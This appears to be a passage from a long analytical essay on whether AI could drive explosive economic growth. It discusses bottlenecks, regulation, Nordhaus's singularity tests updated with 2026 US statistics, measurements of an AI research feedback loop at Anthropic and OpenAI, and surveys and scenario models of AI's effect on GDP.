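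He also doubted that more machines would always produce more of what people want. Self-driving cars can replace drivers, but a thousand extra cars won't get anyone across town sooner and may cause a traffic jam. Much faster travel would need a new kind of vehicle and new infrastructure. An airliner can fly for 25 years. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year would double nine or ten times in that period, so firms would have to scrap equipment long before it wore out.

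Davidson answered that a large increase in output might not need much new infrastructure. Average income worldwide was about $10,000 a year, while some people consumed more than $1 million worth of goods and services. Bringing everyone up to that level would be a hundredfold increase, which would take 18 years at a growth rate of about 30 per cent a year. AI could also provide medical advice, teaching and legal help to everyone, and guide less skilled workers through practical jobs.

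Jones replied that these were different kinds of growth from the one in Davidson's models, which concern the technological frontier. Poor countries already have access to better technology but don't use it, partly because of weak property rights, corruption and conflict. Davidson thought a shortage of skills was also important and that AI could help with it directly. He pointed out that highly skilled people who move to poor countries often earn nearly as much there as in rich ones.

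Jones objected that the services' prices would fall as they became plentiful, so they would soon make up a tiny part of the economy. Davidson accepted that this would eventually happen but expected large gains first, and thought AI might then provide something people valued more, such as much longer lives. At 30 per cent a year, income would multiply about 250 billion times in a century. By the end of the exchange, Jones still regarded sustained growth at that rate as extreme but found it more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade.

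### Regulation and resistance

Governments could slow automation by restricting the training of large AI models, limiting the data that developers may use, or requiring people to do certain jobs. The last would create a bottleneck. If the law required a doctor to approve every prescription, for example, there could be no more prescriptions than doctors could check. Simulations can easily omit such rules, and *GATE* (2025), the paper on Epoch AI's model of automation, leaves them for future versions of the model.

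Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Countries that allowed automation would gain enormous economic and military rewards, and better software keeps reducing the computing power needed to train a given system, which makes restrictions harder to enforce. They expect control of AI to resemble control of nuclear weapons, where international agreements have slowed the spread without stopping it. They also cite England's bans on emigration by skilled workers and on exports of machinery, which smugglers evaded from the 1780s until England abandoned the bans in the 1840s.

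The English bans were meant to keep technology from foreigners, so they are weak evidence about whether a country can restrict machines at home. Displaced workers and owners of old equipment can vote and lobby against machines in their own country. Benjamin Jones thought their opposition would slow automation considerably, since governments already struggle to manage job losses at ordinary growth rates.

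Davidson agreed that political restrictions could cause long delays, but argued that one region without them would be enough to start explosive growth. If a region with 5 per cent of world output grew by 30 per cent a year while the rest grew by 3 per cent, it would account for half of world output after about 13 years. World growth would then be about 16 per cent, and it would reach 27 per cent after another nine years. This assumes that the region could obtain enough materials and that other countries wouldn't cut it off or take away its computers.

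### Institutions and demand for people

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation objects on his personal blog that models like Davidson's treat growth mainly as the accumulation of machines, workers and ideas. He argues that technology and institutions determine how rich a country is in the long run. Migrants from poor countries to the United States immediately close at least 40 per cent of the wage gap with Americans, although their skills haven't changed. Adding a billion machine workers to a badly run country might therefore achieve little.

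The migration evidence doesn't count as strongly against growth in well-run countries, because machine workers there would benefit from the same institutions as migrants do. But Hammond also doubts that those institutions could cope with 30 per cent growth. Courts, planning offices and property laws developed in economies that took decades to double. He expects AI to speed up growth considerably for a while before it settles well below 30 per cent. The models can't test this view because they don't include courts or planning offices that could become overloaded.

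People might also want other people to serve them even when machines could do the job. Hammond gives the example of baristas. Machines can already make coffee, but a barista in Washington earned about $17 an hour, compared with an average wage of $2 to $3 in India, because richer customers pay more for a person's time. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that critics may underestimate AI that can do human work flexibly. That is a good reply unless customers want a person to serve them, rather than just the coffee.

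Services that customers want only from people are another bottleneck in the task model. If these services made up 10 per cent of tasks and the elasticity were 0.5, output could rise tenfold, or a hundredfold if displaced workers moved into them. A preference for human services would limit the eventual size of the economy, but even a strong preference would not necessarily prevent a decade of rapid growth.

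### Measuring output when goods become nearly free

Gross domestic product (GDP) is a country's share of GWP. To measure its real growth, statisticians average the changes in the quantities of different goods, giving more weight to goods on which people spend more. They now update these weights regularly, so a good that becomes plentiful and cheap may count for less and less even as its quantity keeps rising.

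Suppose an economy initially spends half its income on computing and half on care. The amount of care stays constant, computing doubles every year, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. The price of computing relative to care then falls by three quarters with each doubling.

| Years | Amount of computing | Computing's share of spending | Real GDP | Growth in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
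| 0 | 1 | 50 per cent | 1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 33 per cent | 1.33 | 33 per cent |
| 2 | 4 | 20 per cent | 1.60 | 20 per cent |
| 3 | 8 | 11 per cent | 1.78 | 11 per cent |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1 per cent | 2.00 | 0.1 per cent |

After ten years people have a thousand times as much computing, but GDP has only doubled. If statisticians had kept the original prices, they would have reported an economy 512 times as large. Updating the prices gives a better measure of living standards in this example, because people would give up a lot of extra computing for a little more care.

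Farming shows the same effect. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine. But food has become so cheap that agriculture has fallen from about half of American GDP to a couple of per cent. Benjamin Jones used this example to argue that even spectacular progress in one industry may do little for total growth.

AI could transform the supply of software, advice and entertainment while measured growth stayed modest. Entirely new products are also hard to measure, because statisticians have no earlier price to compare them with. If AI led to a drug that added decades to people's lives, GDP might include what patients paid for it but not most of what the extra years were worth to them.

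The answer also depends on whose consumption counts. Davidson suggested separating output that serves people from output that AI systems and robots use. He thought output for machines could keep growing by 30 per cent a year for longer, because an economy of machines building more machines would not depend on how many meals, journeys or hours of care people wanted.

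## What current measurements of the economy and of AI research show

If machines were beginning to replace people across the economy, official statistics should show it well before growth reached 30 per cent. Workers would produce more per hour, and a larger share of income would go to the owners of machines. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for such signs in American data that mostly ended between 2012 and 2015. Five of his seven tests found none. The other two found signs, but if those trends continued at their recent pace, growth would not accelerate until about 2100 or later.

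Official figures for 2025 and 2026 show much the same thing. Meanwhile, the AI industry has been growing several-fold a year, and an industry that keeps growing this fast can go from a tiny share of the economy to dominating it in about five years.

### Nordhaus's seven tests

Nordhaus uses "singularity" for a rapid and continuing rise in economic growth. An earlier version of the paper, Nordhaus (2017), dates it to the year in which growth passes 20 per cent, a lower bar than explosive growth. In his model, a constant number of workers use information capital, such as computers and software, which gets better every year. Output then grows at this rate:

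output growth = capital's share of income × (growth in the amount of capital + improvement in its quality)

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, capital's share of income rises towards 100 per cent. Growth then accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant, according to *Failed Singularity Model*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about Nordhaus's paper. Nordhaus simulated an economy in which capital improves by 10 per cent a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also rose steeply, because total income grew faster than workers' share of it shrank.

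Each test compares one prediction with the American record:

| What Nordhaus examined | What should happen before a singularity | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | It shifts towards the goods whose prices fall fastest | It shifted slightly away from them |
| Productivity | Growth rises | Growth slowed |
| Capital's share of income | It rises towards 100 per cent | It rose by about half a point a year |
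| Price of capital | It falls fast | It fell slowly, except for computers |
| Capital compared with output | The ratio rises ever faster | The ratio fell slowly |
| Information capital's share of all capital | It rises towards 100 per cent | It rose, but would need over a century |
| Wages | Growth rises | Growth slowed |

The consumer test used 89 kinds of spending, some recorded since 1929, to check whether people spend a growing share of their income on whatever is getting cheaper fastest. If they did, fast-improving industries would come to dominate the economy. The shift in spending slowed growth, but only by about 0.1 percentage points a year. A group of six information services, including telephones and internet access, however, gained share as their prices fell.

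The date of 2100 comes from extrapolating the rise in capital's share of income. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when the share passes 80 per cent. The share had been rising by 0.47 points a year since 2000, which would bring it to 80 per cent in about 2100, give or take 20 years. Nordhaus did not know why it was rising. Some economists suspected that much of the increase came from housing or from errors in the data.

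Nordhaus also checked whether the statistics were missing the benefits of new technology, as Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, had argued. If computers were improving faster than the official figures showed, the industries that use them would appear to get more output from the same inputs, so their measured productivity would jump. He found no such broad jump up to 2014.

### Four of the tests on newer figures

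Nordhaus hoped that the tests would provide a "running scoreboard". The latest American releases allow an update on four of them.

| Test | Latest figures | Sign of acceleration? |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Output per hour up 2.1 per cent in a year, TFP up 0.8 per cent in 2025 | Weak at most |
| Capital's share of income | About 47 per cent, the highest since at least 1947 | Yes |
| Capital compared with output | Capital up 2.7 per cent and output up 2.6 per cent in 2025 | No |
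| Wages | Real hourly pay up 1.0 per cent in a year | No |

The headline productivity figure is better than any of these. Output per hour in American business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 5 November. Output grew at 3.7 per cent, with almost no increase in hours worked. But single quarters are a poor guide. The bureau cut its estimate of productivity growth in the first quarter from 0.8 to 0.3 per cent, as Quartz (2026) reported, and raised its estimate for the second from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent. Growth over the three quarters averaged 2.0 per cent.

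Output per hour has grown faster since late 2019, by 2.2 per cent a year compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), a news report on the same release. It is now about 5 per cent higher than it would have been at the old rate. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) describes much recent discussion of a productivity revival. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a jobs website, attributes part of the recent growth to recovery from a slump after firms hired heavily in 2022, and calls the path "steady, if unspectacular".

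TFP is closer to what Nordhaus tested, and it has not accelerated. It grew by about 1 per cent a year between 2000 and 2014. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts growth at 0.8 per cent in 2025, after two years of slowing. Firms increased capital by 2.7 per cent and labour by 1.1 per cent. With the weights these figures imply, capital contributed about 1 percentage point to output growth, labour about 0.7 and TFP the remaining 0.8.

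These numbers are far from Nordhaus's simulation, in which capital improves by 10 per cent a year. Even if better capital accounted for all TFP growth in 2025, capital would be improving by only about 2 per cent a year. At that pace, and with his elasticity of 1.25, capital's share would take well over a century to rise from 47 to 80 per cent.

Capital's share is the only one of the four that clearly points to an acceleration. Workers received 53.0 per cent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. If capital's share, the remaining 47 per cent, grew by Nordhaus's 0.47 points a year, it would reach 80 per cent in the mid-2090s, close to his original date. But workers' share was first reported as 54.1 per cent for the first quarter of 2026, so it appears to have fallen by 1.1 points in half a year. At that pace, capital's share would reach 80 per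 cent in about 2041. Half a year is too short for such a projection, and revisions can easily change the result. In September the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put workers' second-quarter share at 52.8 per cent. Two months later it called 53.0 per cent a record low, so it must have revised the second-quarter figure upwards.

The fall in labour's share has also come without the wage growth that Nordhaus's model predicts. In the model, machines take a larger share of income because they make the economy so productive, and pay rises faster than before. In the United States, real hourly pay fell by 0.1 per cent over the year to the second quarter of 2026 and rose by 1.0 per cent over the year to the third. Higher profit margins or weaker bargaining power for workers could lower labour's share without faster economic growth, and would fit the slow growth in pay at least as well as automation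 does.

### How much warning would the tests give?

Nordhaus claims in the introduction to the published version of his paper, reproduced in Climateer Investing's blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), that the tests can give "early warning signs". In a rough calculation with his model's equations, ignoring wear and tear, anyone watching the figures would have roughly three decades between growth of 10 per cent and growth of 30 per cent. Growth is about 10 per cent when capital's share is about 65 per cent. It reaches 20 per cent some twenty years later, when capital's share is 80 per cent, and 30 per cent about nine years after that.

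The warning period is long because the model assumes that capital improves at a constant rate and that the elasticity never changes. Neither assumption has to hold for AI. A modest technical advance that removed the last bottleneck tasks in a job could make machines much better substitutes for people, and data from before the advance would be little help in predicting what came after. Nordhaus made a similar point about aircraft, where going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot but going from one to none removes the need for pilots.

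Readers of the paper have disagreed about how much weight the tests deserve. In *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the 2021 version, one commenter accepted them as evidence against a singularity soon. They thought periods of slow growth tend to persist, and the present one should delay any acceleration predicted from the long-run curve by at least 20 to 40 years. But they also thought the tests relied on a small amount of short-term data and on strong assumptions about what technological change would look like. On economic arguments alone, they put the chance of a singularity by 2100 at probably below 50 per cent, but saw a meaningful chance of one soon.

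The tests are most useful as evidence against the claim that an acceleration has already begun. They are much weaker evidence about the 2040s, because the economic statistics of the 2020s could look the same whether the economy is heading for a sudden change or for steady growth.

### When a fast-growing industry starts to matter

An industry adds to economic growth in proportion to its size:

contribution to growth = the industry's share of output × its growth rate

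An industry that doubles every year contributes 1 percentage point to economic growth when it makes up 1 per cent of output. If everything else grows by 3 per cent, the industry needs a 1.03 per cent share to raise total growth to 4 per cent, because it displaces some slower-growing output, and a 27.8 per cent share to raise total growth to 30 per cent. Based on Roodman's figure for world output in 2019, these shares would be about $760 billion and $20 trillion a year.

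The industry would soon get from one to the other. Its share nearly doubles each year at first because the rest of the economy hardly grows.

| Years after the industry first adds 1 point | Its share of output | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 per cent | 4.0 per cent |
| 1 | 2.0 per cent | 4.9 per cent |
| 2 | 3.8 per cent | 6.7 per cent |
| 3 | 7.1 per cent | 9.9 per cent |
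| 4 | 12.9 per cent | 15.5 per cent |
| 5 | 22.3 per cent | 24.7 per cent |
| 6 | 35.8 per cent | 37.8 per cent |

Total growth reaches 30 per cent after about five and a half years. If the industry tripled every year, this would take just over three years, and if it grew by 50 per cent a year, eleven. This is much less warning than in Nordhaus's model, and a good part of it could pass before productivity statistics showed a lasting change. American productivity growth, for example, has been 0.7 percentage points faster since 2019 than in the previous cycle, and economists still cannot say for certain whether the change will last.

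Parts of the AI industry have been growing at these rates. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that the revenue of AI companies has roughly tripled each year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Some companies, notably Anthropic, have grown faster. The revenue figures are unaudited estimates.

Neither number can go straight into the formula. Computing capacity measures what chips can do, while the formula uses the value the industry adds to output. If capacity triples and the price per unit falls by two-thirds, spending doesn't change. Adding up chip sales, spending on data centres and AI companies' revenue would also count some money more than once, since builders of data centres buy the chips and AI companies pay to use the data centres. Revenue is also a poor guide to what AI laboratories spend, because most of that money comes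 from investors.

For the same reason, the industry could stop growing quickly before it has much effect on the total. Spending that triples each year would go from 1 per cent of output to more than a quarter in little over three years. Unless world output had begun to grow much faster, the rest of the economy could hardly afford to keep paying. Cunningham and colleagues call this running out of GDP. Local opposition is already an obstacle. They cite a report in *The Economist* that it led American developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion.

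There is little sign of rapid change outside the AI industry. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 business executives, and about nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

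American employment figures are consistent with these answers. Employers had 7.5 million vacancies in September 2026, slightly more than in August, and layoffs were little changed at 1.6 million. About 3.4 million people quit, which workers tend to do when they expect to find another job. Hours worked in business rose slightly in the third quarter. In manufacturing, where most work is physical, output per hour rose at an annual rate of only 0.3 per cent.

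These figures could miss some of AI's benefits. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. They estimated from the answers that the benefit to users was much larger than the companies' revenue, and GDP leaves out the difference.

### From faster coding to finished software

Programming is a good place to look for AI's effects on output, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases had risen by 30 per cent.

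The task model gives one possible explanation. A release also needs someone to decide what to build, test it and deal with users, and AI may speed up these jobs much less than it speeds up coding. With an elasticity of 0.5 between the tasks, a 180 per cent increase in coding would raise releases by 30 per cent if coding made up about 36 per cent of the work. Even unlimited coding would then raise releases by only 56 per cent, unless programmers moved to the other tasks. The comparison is rough because 180 per cent is the largest effect on coding and may not apply to the same work as the average release.

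The effect on the whole economy is smaller than the effect on one industry. If the software industry made up 3 per cent of output and produced 30 per cent more software of the same quality, total output would rise by 0.9 per cent. Spread over three years, this would add 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, and nothing after that. AI would have to help with the rest of the work in software or spread to bigger industries to have a larger effect. Releases also differ greatly in value, so a 30 per cent rise in their number could mean more or less than a 30 per cent rise in useful software.

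Releases may lag behind coding activity because firms need time to reorganise around faster coding, in which case releases should begin to catch up over the next few years. If the limit is instead reviewing and testing, the gap should stay wide until AI can do those jobs too.

### How strong is the research loop?

AI that improves AI research could speed up AI progress before it had much effect on the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues, who include researchers at METR, which tests AI systems, tried to measure whether this feedback loop is strong enough yet to keep progress accelerating without more staff or computing power. Their calculation links three quantities.

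One measurement is how much research it takes to improve algorithms, the methods used to train AI. By one estimate, algorithms become three times as efficient each year, meaning that reaching a given level of ability takes a third of the computing power it took the year before. Research effort, which includes both staff and computing power for experiments, has also roughly tripled each year. So each 1 per cent increase in effort has brought roughly a 1 per cent increase in efficiency.

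Another measurement is how much better AI becomes when algorithms improve. The Epoch Capabilities Index measures ability by combining results from many tests into one score. An increase of about 15 per cent in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by one point. With exact compounding, the figure is 17 per cent.

The least certain quantity is how much research effort rises when AI improves by one point. If it rises by 15 per cent, algorithms eventually become 15 per cent more efficient, which is enough to improve AI by another point, so the loop can sustain itself. If it rises by less, each improvement is smaller than the last.

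Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate by comparing two of Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster, and one influential experiment found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, below the threshold of 15 per cent.

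The next table applies the same calculation to other possible gains. A strength of 1 is the level at which the loop sustains itself.

| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2 per cent | 0.14 |
| 2-fold | 4 per cent | 0.28 |
| 4-fold | 9 per cent | 0.56 |
| 12-fold | 17 per cent | 1.0 |

If the loop has a strength of 0.56, a one-point improvement from outside it leads to another 0.56 points, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. So the loop could already more than double the effect of extra computing power or staff, though it would be too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself.

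The fourfold figure is probably too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would make the loop much weaker. Research also requires large amounts of computing power for experiments, as well as staff. Researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing leading models, according to a 2024 estimate. If a fourfold gain applied only to that third and the usual formula held, research effort would rise 1.6-fold and the strength of the loop would be about 0.19.

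Other evidence suggests a stronger loop. Epoch AI's Anson Ho (2026) estimates that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, not three. If nothing else in the calculation changed, this would raise the loop's strength from 0.56 to about 1.2 and reverse the conclusion. But research effort may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower the strength again.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Suppose AI doubled research productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average gain would still be 9 per cent per point, but the gain over the last four would be 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining loop in the near future. Their result is therefore more useful as a description of the past eighteen months than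 as a forecast.

### What the laboratories measure

The companies that build AI publish several measures of how much research it does for them, and most have risen quickly:

| Measure | Reported change | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of Anthropic's staff | About fourfold, reported in April 2026 | Staff estimated their own gains |
| Lines of code added per Anthropic engineer per day | About eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 | More code isn't necessarily more progress |
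| Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by AI and people | AI did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025 | Covers single decisions, not whole projects |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing power used by AI for coding | Up 100-fold in six months, reported in July 2026 | OpenAI did not give the starting share |

The laboratories publish these figures about their own products, so outsiders can't easily check them. The significance of the growth in OpenAI's coding share also depends on its starting point. A rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent would still leave nearly all computing power for other uses, while a rise from 0.5 to 50 per cent would make coding by AI one of the main activities in its research. The share also measures only how much computing power OpenAI uses for this work, not what that work produces.

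Tests of AI models' research skill give mixed results. Leading models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, such as making a program run faster, but often fail at complicated debugging. In optimisation, an AI system can try thousands of changes and measure each one, whereas a researcher may have to judge whether a new direction is worth months of work.

Outsiders can't estimate the loop properly without figures that the laboratories mostly keep private. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on the laboratories' spending on staff, experiments and AI used for research, and on the share of technical advances that AI produces. Laboratories could also run randomised trials, giving some teams a better model than others and comparing their results. This would directly measure how much research effort rises with each improvement in AI.

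Even a well-measured acceleration in AI research might be temporary. AI could quickly improve the parts of the process that are easy to test, after which the parts that are hard to test would hold back progress. Some improvements also have a limit. If the software that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, perfect software could at most double the speed of those calculations. A laboratory that achieved most of that doubling in one year would report very rapid progress but could not repeat it the next year.

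## What economists, forecasters and markets expect

Economists usually forecast growth of about 2 per cent a year per person to the end of this century. In a survey that ended in February 2026, the typical economist's forecast was only about one percentage point higher if AI progressed very rapidly. Davidson, who had read much of the same research, put the chance of explosive growth this century above 10 per cent.

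### Experts who were not asked about AI

Economists who study climate change need to know how rich the world might be in 2100 and how uncertain that is. For *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) asked a panel of experts nominated by their peers. In slides on the survey's design, Christensen (2015) explained that past data alone might not be informative enough, because the record is short, contains errors and comes from a process that changes over time.

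Each expert gave a median forecast of growth in income per person, along with 10th, 25th, 75th and 90th percentiles. The 90th percentile is the rate that the expert thought growth had a 10 per cent chance of exceeding. *Expert Elicitation of Long Run Economic Growth* (Christensen), an early plan for the survey, divided the century into four periods and covered the United States, China, and groups of richer and poorer countries, as well as the world.

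The experts' combined forecast of global growth to 2100 had a mean of 2.06 per cent a year and a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points. No expert put the 90th percentile above 6 per cent. Christensen and colleagues also made a statistical forecast from past growth. Both methods gave a wider range of growth rates than climate studies had assumed.

The 6 per cent ceiling does not rule out explosive growth, because a 90-year average can stay below 6 per cent even with a late surge. If income per person grew by 2 per cent a year from 2010 to 2090 and then by 30 per cent a year for a decade, the average would be 4.8 per cent. An expert who thought this possible could still have given a 90th percentile below 6 per cent. Twenty years of 30 per cent growth would raise the average to 7.6 per cent. If the combined forecast followed a bell curve, the chance of an average that high would be about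 one in three million.

We can learn little about AI from those odds, because the experts saw growth data only for the twentieth century and nobody asked them about AI. Their answers show what economists expect when they extend the modern record, which is the standard story.

### A survey with three AI scenarios

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked about AI directly. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Superforecasters are people who have proved unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. The survey began in October 2025 and took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour. Open Philanthropy, which had also funded Davidson's study, funded the work.

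Only about 3 per cent of the experts the researchers contacted completed the survey. The 69 economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers, but this changed the results little. Forty-three of the economists worked on growth and technology, 24 worked on AI, and two belonged to a separate group of very prominent economists.

Everyone considered three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

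- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all programming jobs that take five days. Robots wash dishes as fast as people do, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

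An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. The descriptions covered what AI could do, not how widely people used it, and respondents knew that regulation or practical difficulties could delay adoption.

On average, economists gave slow progress a 39 per cent chance, moderate progress 47 per cent and rapid progress 14 per cent. Superforecasters put the chance of rapid progress at 13 per cent, and the public put it at 18 per cent. The respondents then forecast American GDP growth, first taking everything into account and then assuming rapid progress. The table shows each group's median forecast in per cent a year.

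| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid progress | 10th to 90th percentile for the last forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| AI specialists | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 2.3 to 9.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2.5 to 7.1 |

In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the investment writer Joachim Klement reads the slow-progress scenario as adding almost nothing to growth over the next five years, and the moderate-progress scenario as adding 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year.

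Even the economists' overall forecasts are fairly optimistic by the standards of the profession. Their forecast of 2.5 per cent growth for 2025–29 was higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, and the two forecasts for the late 2040s were 1.3 and 1.6 per cent. With rapid AI progress, the American economy would be 25 per cent larger in 2050 than in the economists' overall forecast. Growth would approach the 1951–73 average of about 4 per cent, and income per person might rise faster than it did then because the population would grow more slowly.

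### Do they doubt the technology or its effect?

The economists doubt both that AI will progress rapidly and that rapid progress would greatly raise growth, but the second doubt matters more for explosive growth. Their overall median forecast of 2.5 per cent would be compatible with a 14 per cent chance of 30 per cent growth, because a median doesn't change when a small part of the distribution becomes extreme. Their forecasts for the rapid-progress scenario are more informative. The median economist gave only a 10 per cent chance of growth above 7 per cent, even with machines surpassing people at most tasks by 2030 and the economy having at least 15 years to respond.

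The reason the economists gave most often was slow adoption, since electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Some thought that if progress was rapid, unrest or large numbers of people leaving the workforce could reduce growth.

In this scenario, AI's effect on growth could also be large but not explosive. If AI does "most" tasks, people may still do a few essential ones. Growth also depends on what AI workers cost. An AI worker that cost $60,000 a year to own and lasted three or four years would represent nearly $200,000 of capital. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, machine workers at that price produce growth of only about 5 per cent a year before depreciation, while 30 per cent growth requires a price of about $15,000. But machines that matched people's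 cost in 2030 would probably be much cheaper by 2045, so cost can't fully explain forecasts of 3.5 per cent growth.

Karger and colleagues also tested why individual experts disagreed. Different views about AI's effects accounted for more of the variation in long-run forecasts than different views about AI progress did. This contradicts Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that people mostly agree on the economics and disagree about whether the technology will arrive. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) takes a view similar to Cunningham's, that published estimates differ so much largely because AI researchers expect human-level AI and most economists don't.

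Both findings could be right, because the low estimates that O'Neill and colleagues discuss cover only AI at about the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, while the survey's respondents all considered the same scenarios for future AI. The survey also doesn't fully separate disagreement about AI's capabilities from disagreement about its economic effects. Its scenarios stop in 2030, so two people who both assume slow progress until then may still disagree about what AI will be able to do in 2049. The calculation would count part of that disagreement as disagreement about economic effects.

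The survey is less informative about extreme growth than its size suggests, because the researchers capped growth at 10 per cent to stop a few answers from dominating the combined distributions. In the rapid progress scenario, the AI specialists' combined 90th percentile reached that cap, so they gave at least a one in ten chance to growth of 10 per cent or more. The capped figures don't show how much of that chance was for growth of 30 per cent or more.

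### From a rounding error to 15 per cent

Other economists have calculated what AI would add to output under stated assumptions. Karger and colleagues collected the estimates in this table.

| Estimate | Effect of AI |
|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 percentage points a year on TFP growth |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024 | 0.25 to 0.6 points a year on TFP growth |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.5 to 1.3 points a year on TFP growth |
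| Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | GDP 1.5 per cent higher by 2035 and 3.7 per cent higher by 2075 |

Acemoglu's figure amounts to about 0.7 per cent over ten years. His method multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the saving on each task. He thinks most of the tasks AI can now help with are worth little, or that AI can't yet do them reliably. The method is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of AI with roughly its 2024 abilities. We can't use it to estimate what would happen if AI could do nearly everything, because he assumes that AI affects only a small share of work.

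Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, apply similar accounting to a much wider range of assumptions. They wrote the report for Anthropic, which released it in September 2026 with an online tool that lets people choose their own inputs. The three main scenarios describe the United States at the start of 2030:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
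| Share of people's work that AI could do or help with | 20 per cent | 30 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Share of that work for which people use it | 20 per cent | 40 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35 per cent | 57 per cent | 123 per cent |
| Share of AI's tasks done without a worker | 50 per cent | 75 per cent | 90 per cent |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6 per cent | +8.3 per cent | +32.4 per cent |
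| GDP at 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4 per cent | 5.4 per cent | 15.4 per cent |
| Unemployment | 3.9 per cent | 4.6 per cent | 11.9 per cent |

In the extreme case, people use AI for 60 per cent of the half of their work that it can affect, or 30 per cent of all their work. The 123 per cent gain on that work is 0.8 in logarithms, and labour receives 60 per cent of income. Multiplying 0.3 by 0.8 by 0.6 gives a productivity gain of about 14 per cent, close to the full model's 13.4 per cent. Firms also build up 56 per cent more capital than they would have without AI, which raises the GDP gain to 32 per cent.

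Growth reaches 15 per cent because nearly all of this happens after 2027. That growth might not last. The model applies AI only to cognitive work, which accounts for 62 per cent of employment. By 2030 people use AI for nearly half of that work, so its contribution could roughly double before they used it for all of it. After that, growth would slow unless AI became more productive at each task or robots took over physical work. Fifteen per cent is also half the threshold for explosive growth, and it applies to only one country.

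The model could also understate growth. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, so their model can't produce explosive growth through research. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent by 2030. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, more than one outside reviewer thought this underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress. Others thought the extreme case worked better as a thought experiment than as a scenario.

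The scenarios from Korinek and colleagues show what would happen if several assumptions held together. They are not forecasts, because Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities and call none of the scenarios a prediction. In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by about 8 per cent a year on average between 2025 and 2029. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist's 90th percentile for growth in those years was 5.5 per cent, even assuming rapid AI progress.

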